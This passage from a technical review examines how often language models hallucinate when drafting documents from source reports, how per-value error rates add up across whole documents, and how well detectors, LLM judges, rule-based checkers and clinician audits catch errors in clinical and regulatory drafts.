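| Software packages | No | No such package | Package mentions | 3.63–5.02% |
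| RIKER (2025), 128,000 tokens | Yes | A specific answer | Unanswerable questions | 7.9–96.3% |
| DDR-Bench, company filings | Yes | True but unsupported | Insights | 0–7.95% |
| DDR-Bench, hospital records | Yes | True but unsupported | Insights | 0–9.09% |

RIKER's fabrication rate covers only its unanswerable questions, which are designed to detect fabrication, while DDR-Bench samples from whatever the model wrote. The two results therefore do not show that models are safer with hospital records than with leases.

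### Developers' figures for newer models

Developers publish test results for new models in documents called system cards. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, reports results on a set of hard factual questions without web search. Of the model's responses, 60.1% were correct, 27.0% were wrong, and 12.9% were statements that it was unsure. Excluding the unsure responses, 31% were wrong. Anthropic's main measure subtracts the wrong answers from the right ones, so it doesn't reward guessing the way plain accuracy does.

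A model's hallucination rate depends on whether claims or responses are counted. According to the news site Aigazine, OpenAI's figures from December 2025 show that 0.8% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims were incorrect, while 5.8% of its responses contained at least one major error. These figures can both be true because one response makes many claims. If each response made about seven claims and each claim had a 0.8% chance of being wrong, then 1 − 0.992⁷, or about 5.5%, of responses would contain an error. *GPT‑5.2* (2025), a commentary on the release, cites an average hallucination rate of 10.9%, which fell when the model could browse the web. Rates quoted for the same model can therefore differ by more than a factor of ten.

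A relative improvement is even harder to use. *Reading OpenAI's '52% Fewer Hallucinations' Claim* discusses OpenAI's announcement that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than its predecessor on prompts about medicine, law and finance. That could mean a fall from roughly 2% to 1% or from roughly 20% to 10%, and a drafter would plan very differently for each.

Published scores may also come from more favorable settings than a drafter uses. OpenAI noted in its September 2026 announcement of GPT-6 Astra that the model's scores were "the maximum at any effort" (Fortune, 2026). Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune that the system card doesn't always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations, which include an internal hallucination benchmark.

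Leaderboards are more consistent but often combine several abilities into one score. Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, ranks first in Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* with an index of 65. That index covers nine evaluations, including AA-Omniscience, which tests factual recall, and several that test coding or science. A model could rise in the ranking by getting better at coding while hallucinating as often as before.

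GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview are all older than Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, so their hallucination rates are only a rough guide to those of the newer models, and probably too high. But a newer model can also make more errors than its predecessor. By OpenAI's count, GPT-5.1 Thinking got 1.5% of its claims wrong, up from 1.1% for GPT-5 Thinking.

### From values to documents

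A small error rate per value can mean an error in nearly every document. If each of n values has the same probability p of being wrong, and the errors are independent, then

expected errors = n × p

chance of no errors = (1 − p)ⁿ

A document with 300 values and a 1% error rate will have three errors on average and about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of having none. The table gives the results for other rates.

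| Values wrong | Average errors in 300 values | Chance of none in 300 | Chance of none in 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15 | Almost zero | 7.7% |
| 1% | 3 | 4.9% | 60.5% |
| 0.1% | 0.3 | 74.1% | 95.1% |
| 0.01% | 0.03 | 97.0% | 99.5% |

To have a 95% chance of getting all 300 values right, the model would need an error rate of no more than about one in 5,800. None of the benchmarks above is large enough to confirm such a low rate for a particular drafting task.

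The calculation needs a rate per value, but RIKER's fabrication rate is per gap. Suppose a template has 300 fields and the source reports lack the information for 20 of them. A model that fills 10% of such gaps will fabricate two values on average and has about a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of fabricating none. It may also misstate values in the other 280 fields.

If 1% of values are wrong, documents with 300 values each will average three errors whether or not the errors are independent, but the 5% chance that a document has no errors assumes independence. In 100 such documents with 300 errors in all, about five will have no errors if the errors fall independently. If all the errors fall in ten documents, those ten will average 30 errors each and the other 90 will have none.

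Errors in real drafts probably cluster. If a model misreads the unit at the top of a column, it may get every value in that column wrong, and a wrong dose early in a draft can reappear in the conclusions. In the citation test, errors clustered strongly by topic. Seifi and Seyfi found that all ten of Grok-4's references on high pressure inside the skull were accurate, while all ten were inaccurate on each of two other topics. Grok-4 got 73% of its references wrong overall, so if its errors had been independent, the chance of ten accurate references on any given topic would have been about two in a million.

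Different models can make the same errors. Churilov found 104 nonexistent package names that all five models invented. Multiplying two models' error rates would therefore underestimate how often both are wrong about the same thing.

When errors cluster, a document is more likely to be error-free than the formula predicts, but spot checks are less reliable. A reviewer who checks 20 values from the easy part of a draft may find no errors and approve a table in which every number is wrong.

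### What a drafting job adds

Most benchmarks score models' answers to questions. A drafter also has to decide what to include, and a model can keep its hallucination rate low by including very little, so a rate of zero doesn't mean a document is complete. Gemini 2.5 Pro had no hallucinations in its sample of insights from hospital records, but its insights supported only about a fifth of the facts that DDR-Bench had extracted from the same patients' clinical notes. The models weren't told which facts to look for, so the missing facts weren't strictly omissions.

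RIKER's documents come from templates that state facts in consistent ways, whereas laboratory reports can be scans, with abbreviations, footnotes that change a table's meaning and two versions of the same result. Roig describes success on RIKER as necessary but not sufficient for success on real documents, which seems right. A model that can't find the rent in an artificial lease shouldn't be used to summarize toxicology studies, but a model that passes this test may still fail with a badly scanned appendix.

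These tests would miss some faults. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's own finding from a biology exercise that Mythos 5.2 sometimes cites literature only shallowly relevant to the point at hand. Checking that each reference exists would not catch this, nor would a reader who didn't open the paper.

Benchmarks also rarely weight errors by the harm they could do. The citation test separated typos from inventions, but RIKER counts an invented pet deposit the same as an invented tenant. In a drug application, a wrong page number and a wrong NOAEL might each count as one error in 300, but only the wrong NOAEL could affect the dose people receive. Clinicians who read whole drafts can make that distinction and can also check for omissions.

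## Methods for detecting hallucinations, and how well they test

Few clinicians have time to check every number in every draft, so researchers have built software to detect hallucinations. Huang and colleagues sort these detectors by the type of hallucination they detect. A factuality detector compares the output with facts about the world or looks for signs of uncertainty in the model. Someone drafting from laboratory reports usually needs a faithfulness detector, which compares the output with the text the user supplied.

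### What a detector has to achieve

Recall, or sensitivity, is the share of errors that a detector flags. Specificity is the share of correct statements that it does not flag, and precision is the share of flagged statements that are wrong. A detector with high recall and high specificity can still have poor precision if errors are rare.

Suppose a draft has 300 values, three of them wrong, and a detector has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. On average it flags 2.7 of the wrong values (3 × 0.9) and 14.85 of the correct ones (297 × 0.05), so its precision is 2.7 / (2.7 + 14.85), or about 15%. The table shows how precision changes with the number of errors and the specificity, keeping sensitivity at 90%.

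| Wrong values in 300 | Specificity | Errors flagged | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 95% | 27 | 13.5 | 67% |
| 3 | 95% | 2.7 | 14.9 | 15% |
| 3 | 99% | 2.7 | 3.0 | 48% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 2.7 | 0.3 | 90% |

The detector is equally good in the first two rows. Its precision falls only because the draft has fewer errors. As drafting models improve, a flag from the same detector becomes less likely to mark a real error.

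Checking 18 flags is still far less work than checking 300 values. But a reviewer who checks only the flags has a 27% chance (1 − 0.9³) of leaving at least one wrong value in the document, even if they check the last flag as carefully as the first.

Most detectors produce a score, and the user sets the threshold above which a statement is flagged. Researchers therefore often report the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen error scores higher than a randomly chosen correct statement. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. A high AUC does not guarantee high precision. One detector in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) had an AUC of 0.889 on one test set, but its precision was 0.30, so seven in ten flags were false alarms. It also found only 58% of the hallucinations. The paper gives identical figures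 for AUC and accuracy, so one of them may be a mistake. If the accuracy figure is right, only about 6% of the items were hallucinations.

### Checking atomic claims against outside sources

Fact-checking a long text usually involves splitting it into atomic claims and looking for evidence on each one. Much of this work goes back to FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023. Its score is the share of claims that a trusted source supports.

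The sentence "In a four-week study in rats, the drug caused liver damage at 15 mg/kg a day" contains at least four claims: the study lasted four weeks, it used rats, the drug caused liver damage, and the damage occurred at 15 mg/kg a day. If the damage occurred at 50 mg/kg, three of the four are right and the sentence scores 75%. This score is more informative than marking the whole sentence wrong but, like most benchmarks, it doesn't account for how much harm each error could do.

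Splitting text into claims can itself introduce errors. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) describes a hospital summary that listed several tests, including an echocardiogram, and said that they showed no sign of several conditions, including an infection around the eyes. A model extracted the claim that the echocardiogram showed no infection around the eyes. The summary was reasonable, but the extracted claim made no sense because an echocardiogram is an ultrasound of the heart.

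Researchers have tested these detection methods mostly on biographies, with Wikipedia as the trusted source. A source like Wikipedia can be used to check general statements in a drug application, such as which agency reviews a trial, but not the results of an unpublished rat study, which appear only in the laboratory's report.

A model can also check claims against its own memory. In a method called Chain-of-Verification, it writes questions about its draft, answers them and looks for conflicts between the answers and the draft. This needs no search, but Huang and colleagues caution that models aren't reliable databases of facts. If the model learned a wrong half-life and put it in the draft, the check will probably produce the same value.

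### Looking for signs of uncertainty

Other factuality detectors need no outside source, because they assume that a model is more likely to be wrong when it is uncertain. The simplest use the probabilities the model gave to its tokens. One method that Huang and colleagues describe takes the lowest token probability within each key concept. If a model gives "7" a probability of 64% and "11" 20%, and the decoder draws "11", the low probability is a warning. But a low probability can also mean that the probability was split between interchangeable words, such as "began" and "started". Some companies also don't show users these probabilities.

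SelfCheckGPT, from Manakul and colleagues, detects hallucinations without needing probabilities. It asks the model the same question several times and checks whether the statements in one response agree with the others. Invented details tend to change from one response to the next.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this idea into a number. They sampled ten answers to each question and grouped those with the same meaning. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other, so "7 hours" and "the effect began seven hours after the dose" would go together when both answer a question about onset. The semantic entropy is

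H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of group i. In the simplest version, it is just the share of the answers in that group.

Suppose a model answers a question about a drug's onset time ten times, giving 7 hours six times, 11 hours three times and 9 hours once. Then

H = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90

The entropy is in nats because the formula uses natural logarithms. If all ten answers had different meanings, the entropy would be ln 10, or 2.30 nats. The grouping matters because without it, the entropy would also be 2.30 nats if all ten answers gave 7 hours in different words.

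If all ten answers give 11 hours, the entropy is −1 × ln 1 = 0, the same as if all ten gave the correct 7. Farquhar and colleagues state that their method doesn't help when a model is consistently wrong. This is a serious gap for drafting, because a model that reads the wrong row of a table may read the same row every time.

The entropy also applies to the question as a whole, so in the example it is 0.90 whether the onset time in the draft is 7 or 11. It gives a reviewer reason to look up the onset time but doesn't indicate whether the value in the draft is correct.

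Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy had an average AUC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy calculated without grouping answers by meaning. The models were from 2023 or earlier. The method catches errors that vary from one answer to the next. For example, when asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes named the correct mutation, KRAS G12C, and sometimes G12D.

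The grouping can cause false alarms too. When a model gave the launch date of a television service as 1 October 1998 in some answers and 1998 in others, the method put these in different groups and flagged the answer as uncertain. A drafter could see the same false alarm with any value that a model sometimes rounds. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (2025) describes a variant that treats similarity as a matter of degree. That might help with dates, but it could be risky for doses, since a sentence that gives "15 mg" is very similar to one that gives "50 mg".

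A long draft needs more work, because two versions may differ only in the topics they cover. Farquhar and colleagues therefore split biographies into claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and sampled three new answers to each question. This process is slow. *SEReDeEP* (2025) discusses a shortcut that estimates the entropy from the model's internal activity during a single run but loses about 10% in precision.

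### Why some detectors looked better than they were

To test a detector, researchers need to know which answers are wrong. Many used ROUGE, which measures how many words an answer shares with a reference answer, and counted low-scoring answers as hallucinations. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested this practice on 200 answers, each graded by three people and chosen to include many on which ROUGE and an LLM judge disagreed. Both methods found 96% of the wrong answers, but 74% of the answers the LLM judge flagged were wrong, compared with 40% of those ROUGE flagged.

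The paper then rescored existing detectors using the judge's labels. On one question set, the AUC of a detector based on token probabilities fell from 0.852 to 0.584, barely better than guessing. The paper reports this as a 45.9% drop because it divides the difference by the lower score, but the drop is 31% when measured from the original score. Semantic entropy held up better than most. Its average fell from 0.782 to 0.712 for one model and rose slightly for the other.

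Answer length explains part of the difference. ROUGE gave low scores to nearly all answers longer than 100 tokens, even correct ones, so a detector could do well by reacting to length. With the better labels and five example answers in the prompt, the average length of a model's sampled answers still gave an AUC of 0.71 for one model and 0.72 for the other, compared with 0.73 and 0.77 for semantic entropy. Wrong answers did tend to be longer, but length doesn't help detect errors in a template field that holds one number.

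These tests used two small models answering trivia-style questions, so the exact figures won't carry over to newer systems. Comparing detectors with length is still good practice, and a hospital considering a complicated detector should ask how much better it does than counting words.

### Reading the model's internal activity

A probe is a small classifier that estimates, from a model's internal activity, whether a token belongs to a hallucination. The simplest kind calculates

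p = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the list of numbers that represents the model's state at that token, w and b are weights learned from labelled examples, and σ converts the result to a probability between 0 and 1. The calculation adds almost nothing to the cost of writing, so it can run while the draft appears.

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to find invented names, dates and citations in long answers. They used Claude Sonnet 4 with web search to label the training examples. They also tried a stronger version of the probes that adds LoRA adapters (small adjustable parts) to the model. The table gives AUCs for Llama 3.3 70B.

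| Test | Semantic entropy | Simple probe | Probe with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short trivia answers | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Long medical answers | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |

Semantic entropy did much worse on long answers than on short ones, while the probes' performance fell less. But even the better probe found only 72% of the invented details in long factual answers, at a cut-off where it also flagged 10% of the real ones. At those rates, in a draft with 300 values and three errors, it would catch about two of the errors and wrongly flag about 30 correct values. Obeso and colleagues themselves say this isn't reliable enough for high-stakes use.

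The labels were also imperfect. When the researchers planted errors in Wikipedia passages, the labelling system found 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged details. Some of the probes' apparent mistakes may therefore be labelling errors.

The bigger problem for drafting is that Obeso and colleagues didn't train the probes to detect contradictions of a supplied document. They also note that many errors connect real things wrongly, so there is no invented name or date to flag. A draft makes this kind of error if it gives the NOAEL as 50 mg/kg when 50 mg/kg was the top dose.

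Probes need access to a model's internals, which companies such as OpenAI don't give to ordinary users. But a probe on one model usually lost only 0.02 to 0.04 of AUC on text written by another model, so a drafter could use a probe on a freely available model to check a closed model's draft.

*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports much higher scores for probes, with AUCs of at least 0.997 on the HaluEval-QA question set, where methods based on repeated sampling did no better than chance. This test probably overstates how well the probes detect hallucinations. HaluEval contains false answers that a model was prompted to write, and *The Illusion of Progress* found that these tend to be longer than the true ones, so a probe could learn to recognize the style of deliberately false answers instead. On TruthfulQA, a harder set, these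 probes scored between 0.904 and 0.925, which is closer to what Obeso and colleagues found.

### Five ways to compare a draft with its source

Huang and colleagues sort faithfulness detectors into five families. The table applies each family to a source that reads "The effect began after 7 hours, and heart rate increased." The last two columns show what each family could detect, judging from how it works.

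| Family | What it does | "7 hours" becomes "11 hours" | "Increased" becomes "decreased" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap of facts | Counts words, names, numbers or relations that the draft and source share | Yes, if it matches numbers and 11 isn't elsewhere in the source | Only if it extracts relations |
| Trained classifier | Estimates whether the source implies the draft | If it trained on examples with altered numbers | Probably, since the two words contradict each other |
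| Question answering | Asks the same questions of the draft and the source | If it asks when the effect began | If it asks what happened to heart rate |
| Uncertainty | Measures how unsure the model was | Only if the model wavered | Only if the model wavered |
| LLM judge | Reads both texts and gives a verdict | Usually | Less reliably |

Word overlap is the weakest method for detecting hallucinations. If the source reads "The effect began after 7 hours", the incorrect sentence "The effect began after 11 hours" matches five of its six words, in order, and gets a ROUGE score of 0.83. The correct sentence "Onset was at 7 h" matches only the 7 and scores 0.18. With the usual cut-off of 0.3, a checker would accept the incorrect sentence and reject the correct one.

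Matching names and numbers would catch the 11 hours unless the source contained another 11. Matching relations can go further by extracting something like "effect – began after – 7 hours" from the source and comparing the whole unit, but its accuracy is limited by that of the extraction software.

Classifiers are trained on pairs of sentences to judge whether one implies the other. A draft's source is usually much longer than a sentence, and Huang and colleagues report that this mismatch limits how well the classifiers work. Some researchers split the source into sentences and combine the scores for each. Others create training examples by altering correct text with fixed rules, which could include swapping numbers.

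Question answering is easy for a reviewer to follow because the output is a question with two conflicting answers. But its questions typically come from items in the draft, so it misses any warning that the draft left out.

### LLM judges and altered numbers

LLM judges are the most flexible of the five and have become the usual choice. *NumPert* (Aarnes and Setty, 2025) tested how well they handle numbers. It took real claims from fact-checking websites, each with a text containing the evidence, and altered the number in the true claims. A judge should reject an altered claim if the new number is wrong and accept it if the number is merely rounded. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts for four of the models, with no examples in the prompt.

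| Model | Accepts the original | Accepts a rounded number | Rejects a random replacement | Rejects a wrong number in words | Rejects a flipped sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 75% | 89% | 86% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83% | 61% | 97% | 84% | 55% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 85% | 81% | 79% | 57% | 25% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 87% | 72% | 91% | 69% | 63% |

GPT-5 rejected 89% of the replacements, but it also rejected 24% of the original true claims, so part of its success with wrong numbers may come from a general tendency to reject claims. At that false-alarm rate, it would flag about 71 of the 297 correct values in a 300-value draft. This estimate is probably too high, because the test claims often require a reader to combine several pieces of evidence, and matching a dose to one line of a report should be easier.

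Flipped signs were much harder to detect. When the researchers changed figures such as "4%" to "−4%", GPT-5 missed two thirds of the changes. Only 51 claims suited this test, and the researchers didn't try changing "rose by 4%" to "fell by 4%", which is a more likely error in a real draft. Still, the result suggests that a judge that catches wrong numbers may miss reversed directions.

Adding examples of altered claims to the prompt made Gemini 2.5 Flash, with its reasoning mode on, more likely to reject claims in general. It rejected 88% of claims with flipped signs, up from 59%, but accepted 63% of the original true claims, down from 72%.

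Current models would probably do better than these older ones. The test also leaves out a common type of error in drafts. A model that misreads a table tends to copy the wrong number from it, but the test's random replacements usually appear nowhere in the evidence.

### VeriFact and patient records

Chung and colleagues built VeriFact to check statements about a patient against that patient's own records. It splits both the text being checked and all the clinical notes into sentences or atomic claims. For each statement, it retrieves up to 50 related facts from the notes. A judge, Llama 3.1 70B, then labels the statement "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Not Addressed". "Not Supported" covers contradictions and statements that are only partly right, while "Not Addressed" means the notes don't mention it. In principle, the labels separate misstated details from fabricated ones.

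In one example, VeriFact caught a summary that wrongly gave worsening septic shock as the reason doctors had put a patient on a breathing tube. The patient did have worsening septic shock, but according to the notes, the doctors had placed the tube for a procedure.

To test VeriFact, 25 clinicians labelled 13,290 statements from summaries of 100 hospital stays, with three clinicians labelling each statement. This took 1,618 hours, or about two and a half minutes per label. The researchers settled disagreements by majority vote or discussion and compared VeriFact's labels with the result. The table covers the model-written summaries.

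| Unit | VeriFact's agreement with the final labels | Clinicians' agreement with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 92.7% | 84.7% |
| Atomic claims | 88.8% | 88.5% |

The paper's abstract suggests that VeriFact exceeds the average clinician by comparing VeriFact's 92.7% agreement on sentences with clinicians' 88.5% agreement on atomic claims. On atomic claims, the two rates were practically equal. VeriFact was also compared with final labels, from which many individual mistakes had been removed, while clinicians were compared with each other, so either could be wrong when they disagreed. If two clinicians each matched the truth 94% of the time and erred independently, they would agree with each other only about 89% of the time. A single clinician may therefore be more accurate than VeriFact on atomic claims and about as accurate on sentences.

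Overall agreement also depends heavily on the easy cases. The notes supported most statements in the model-written summaries, so a checker that approved everything would also have scored well. The labels are least certain for the statements a detector is meant to find. Where at least one clinician chose "Not Supported" for an atomic claim, agreement among the clinicians fell to 34%, about what results if one clinician objects and the other two see no problem.

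VeriFact did worse on summaries written by clinicians, which contained information that wasn't in the notes. Agreement on atomic claims reached only 79%, even after the researchers merged the two negative labels. Chung and colleagues expect a similar decline if a clinician edits a model's draft and adds things they know from the bedside. The system also treats the notes as true, so a mistake copied from an old note would pass.

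The dataset page, *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (2026), lists a later version of the study, published in *NEJM AI* in December 2025. According to Open Source For You's *Open VeriFact-BHC From Stanford Sets New Standard For Verifying Clinical AI Text*, agreement in that version was 93.2% on 13,070 statements, which doesn't change the overall conclusion much.

### Panels of judges, and judges for omissions

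Several models can judge the same fact and vote on it. *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries* used five models to check facts in summaries of cancer research. The panel agreed best with human experts when a fact needed approval from four of the five models, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.67. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1. The experts agreed less with one another, with kappas between 0.36 and 0.43. Fewer hallucinations got through as the number of judges rose. However, judges can make the same mistakes, just as different models invent the same software packages, so five votes provide less evidence than five independent checks.

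VeriFact can't detect omissions, because it checks only the statements in the draft. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* describes a method in which clinicians first list the key facts that a discharge summary must contain, and a jury of models then votes on whether each one is there. The jury agreed with the majority of seven physicians with a kappa of 0.81, compared with 0.67 for a single expert. This seems the most promising approach to omissions, though someone still has to write the list. For regulatory documents, that may take little extra work, because templates and guidelines already specify much of the content.

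Judges can also grade a whole document. *Artificial Authority*, a review of their use in healthcare, describes one that scored summaries of patient records on nine qualities, including accuracy and thoroughness. Its scores closely tracked those of clinicians, and it took 22 seconds per summary, compared with about ten minutes for a physician. Such scores are useful for comparing two drafting systems, but a summary can get a good overall grade even if it contains a wrong dose.

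### Checking numbers with ordinary programs

An ordinary program that compares 7 with 11 will report a difference every time. Once it has the right two numbers, it will also almost never flag a correct value, so it can reach the very high specificity needed to check a draft with few errors, unlike an LLM judge that wrongly rejects even 5% of correct values.

Finding the right two numbers to compare is difficult because tables can describe the same thing differently. One table may use the label "Participants with at least one adverse event" where another uses "Any side effect, n (%)". Lu, Zheng and Han (2026), in *Bridging Probabilistic LLMs and Deterministic Statistical Validation*, address this with PROVE, a system that checks the tables, figures and listings of clinical trials. A language model identifies what each row and column means, and fixed rules then do all the arithmetic. One rule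 recalculates each percentage from its count and total. Another checks that a subgroup doesn't have more events than the group containing it, and others compare related tables.

Lu and colleagues, who work for the drug companies Daiichi Sankyo and Bristol Myers Squibb, simulated ten sets of cancer trial results and planted 15 errors in each. When the labels in the tables matched those in the rules, every automated version found all the errors with no false alarms. The researchers then reworded some of the table labels without changing their meaning. The table gives the average results after this rewording.

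| How the system matched labels | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Exact wording | 0.986 | 0.474 |
| Similar spelling | 0.986 | 0.474 |
| Similar vectors | 0.986 | 0.474 |
| Language model | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Human review, without AI | 0.526 | 0.467 |

All four automated versions used the same arithmetic, so the improvement came entirely from reading the labels better. The version with a language model missed one error in total. Matching by similar spelling reached a recall of only 0.588, far below the language model version, even on a more lenient count that treats an error as caught whenever any rule flags the altered number.

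The human figures, which look alarming, come from a hurried review. Seven biostatisticians each checked one set for at least 15 minutes and were encouraged to continue for up to 45 more. Drug companies normally also have a second programmer produce the results independently, but this test left out that step.

PROVE's own figures also have limits. The researchers drew the planted errors from the types that its rules cover, so the recall of 0.993 does not measure how well it detects other types. The errors were also artificial, and the documents were clean and had a standard layout. Many of the rules test whether numbers agree with each other, so they will miss a wrong count if it appears in every table and listing, along with a percentage calculated from it.

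A draft in ordinary prose raises further problems. The table shows the results when a program checks only whether each number in the draft appears somewhere in the source.

| Source | Draft | Result | What the program needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onset at 7.46 hours | "about 7.5 hours" | False alarm | A rounding rule |
| 50 mg/kg | "50,000 micrograms/kg" | False alarm | Unit conversion |
| 5 of 40 animals | "12.5% of animals" | False alarm | A formula to recalculate the value |
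| NOAEL 15 mg/kg, top dose 50 mg/kg | "The NOAEL was 50 mg/kg" | Missed error | The label that goes with each number |
| Weight fell by 12% | "Weight rose by 12%" | Missed error | The direction, or the weights before and after |

Even rounding takes care. If one person rounds 7.46 to 7.5 and another rounds that to a whole number, the result is 8, but rounding 7.46 directly gives 7. A tolerance wide enough to accept the 8 would also accept a 7 misread as an 8. Programs can also round differently from people. Most people round 12.5% to 13%, but Python's standard rounding function gives 12. PROVE deals with this by having the rounding rules specified in advance.

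Derived values are harder to check because a number that appears nowhere in the source, such as a mean, could be a correct calculation or a fabrication. A checking program can distinguish the two only if it has a record of which values were used. A drafting system could provide this by recording the source cells and the formula for every number it writes. The program could then repeat the calculation instead of searching for the result.

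*DOSSIER* (Zhang, Nagesh and colleagues, 2024) applies the same division of labour to statements about patients. Given a claim such as "The patient took blood thinners within the past 12 hours", a language model writes a database query, and the database returns the answer from the patient's record. The query can also draw on medical reference data, so a record of nitroprusside supports a claim that the patient received a vasodilator, a drug that widens blood vessels. The lookup is exact, but if the model writes the wrong query, the result does not test the claim. A reviewer can read the query and check it more easily than a judge's verdict.

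Some errors contain nothing that a program can compare with the source. In the VeriFact example, the summary gave the wrong reason for the breathing tube but misquoted no numbers, so finding the error required a judge or a clinician who read the notes.

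## Expert audits of clinical documents drafted by models

In an expert audit, clinicians check a model's draft against its source and record any errors. Some audits also rate the harm each error could do, or compare the draft with one written by a colleague. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, cites a review of 30 studies, only one of which analysed the risks to patients. It also notes that published hallucination rates range from 1.47% to 61.6%. The lowest rate matches the result of one of the largest audits.

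### A sentence-by-sentence audit

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, tested 18 set-ups for writing notes from the transcripts of 25 mock primary care consultations, producing 450 notes. Clinicians wrote the notes in one set-up and GPT-4 wrote them in the others, most of which differed in the prompt or the steps the model followed.

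Fifty doctors took part. Two of them checked each note against its transcript, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. Hallucinations were sentences in the note that nothing in the transcript supported, and omissions were clinically relevant sentences in the transcript that were missing from the note. Either error was "major" if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

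| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Errors | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 (44% of the errors) | 286 (16.7% of the errors) |
| Errors per note | 0.42 | 3.8 |
| Major errors per note | 0.19 | 0.64 |

Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more likely than omissions to cause harm. This is true when comparing one hallucination with one omission, but omissions were so much more common that major omissions outnumbered major hallucinations by more than three to one. The hallucination and omission rates also have different denominators. The 3.45% omission rate is a share of all sentences in the consultations, including greetings and small talk that no note should repeat, so the rate among relevant sentences must be higher.

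Of the 191 hallucinations, 82 were fabrications. Another 56 were negations, most of which contradicted something said in the consultation. Major hallucinations were most common in the plan, which sets out next steps for colleagues and patients. A colleague who wasn't in the room would have trouble spotting a false negation there.

The 1.47% is an average over good and bad set-ups, not the error rate of any one system. A set-up that had the model list the facts before writing produced 54 of the 191 hallucinations, while one of the best produced three. The results of the best set-ups are probably too favorable, because Asgari and colleagues refined their prompts on the same 25 consultations they used for scoring. They also had a commercial interest, as their 2024 preprint gives their affiliation as Tortus AI, and the first prompts they tested came from their own product.

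### When an inference counts as a hallucination

Doctors often write visit notes in the SOAP format: subjective (what the patient reports), objective (what the doctor finds), assessment and plan. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues, 2026) argues that these notes are supposed to interpret the conversation, so evaluators shouldn't call a statement a hallucination just because nobody said it aloud.

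They had an LLM judge check notes from 100 consultations under two sets of rules. The literal rules required each claim to appear explicitly in the transcript. The revised rules also accepted paraphrases, other names for the same drug and any "medically reasonable inference". Claims that contradicted the conversation or had no basis in it still counted as hallucinations, as did any specific dose, frequency or duration without an equivalent in the conversation. The table gives some of their examples.

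| Claim in the note | What the transcript contains | Literal rules | Revised rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nausea without emesis | Nausea but no vomiting | Hallucination | Supported |
| Takes lisinopril | Takes Zestril, a brand of lisinopril | Hallucination | Supported |
| Peptic ulcer disease | Typical symptoms, daily ibuprofen and a test for ulcer-causing bacteria, but no diagnosis | Hallucination | Supported |
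| Consider referral to a specialist if symptoms persist | No mention of a referral | Hallucination | Supported |
| Family history of colorectal cancer | No mention of it | Hallucination | Hallucination |

The average hallucination rate for the same notes was 35.2% under the literal rules and 9.1% under the revised ones. Human annotators put the rate at 10.4%.

The first two changes are clearly right, since "emesis" means vomiting. The diagnosis is debatable, because the doctor had ordered the test to find out whether it was correct. The referral is much harder to accept, because the doctor never suggested it, yet a signed note would record it as part of the plan. It would count as a hallucination under the rule Asgari and colleagues used, and it appears in the part of the note where they found major hallucinations most often.

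The close match between 9.1% and 10.4% is also weaker evidence than it looks, because two reviewers can flag the same share of claims without flagging the same claims. The revised judge had other advantages, including a database of medical terms, so the new definition may not explain the whole drop.

The paper's sample note contains a fabricated value, "a 15 pack-year history" of smoking. A pack-year means 20 cigarettes a day for a year, but in the transcript the patient says he smoked for about fifteen years, not how much. Doctors in the United States use pack-years to help decide who should be screened for lung cancer, so the invented figure could affect that decision. The note also gives his age as 54, which isn't in the transcript but could have come from his chart. Vachhani and colleagues list neither value among the claims they classify for this consultation. The two hallucinations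 they do list, the colorectal cancer and an allergy to sulfonamides, don't appear in the printed note.

### AI scribes in real use

An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the note, which the clinician then edits and signs. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports on a trial at the University of California, Davis, where 31 physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes in July and August 2024. The physicians assessed 356 drafts from their own visits.

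The physicians looked for hallucinations, meaning inaccurate information that nobody had discussed, and for omissions, meaning anything missing that they would have included themselves. They also looked for "accidental inclusions", which were real parts of the conversation that the scribe wrongly included or attributed to the wrong person. One note listed a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's. The physicians rated each error's potential harm from 0 to 5.

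| Error | Drafts affected | Rated 4 or 5 for harm |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 64 (18.0%) | 7 |
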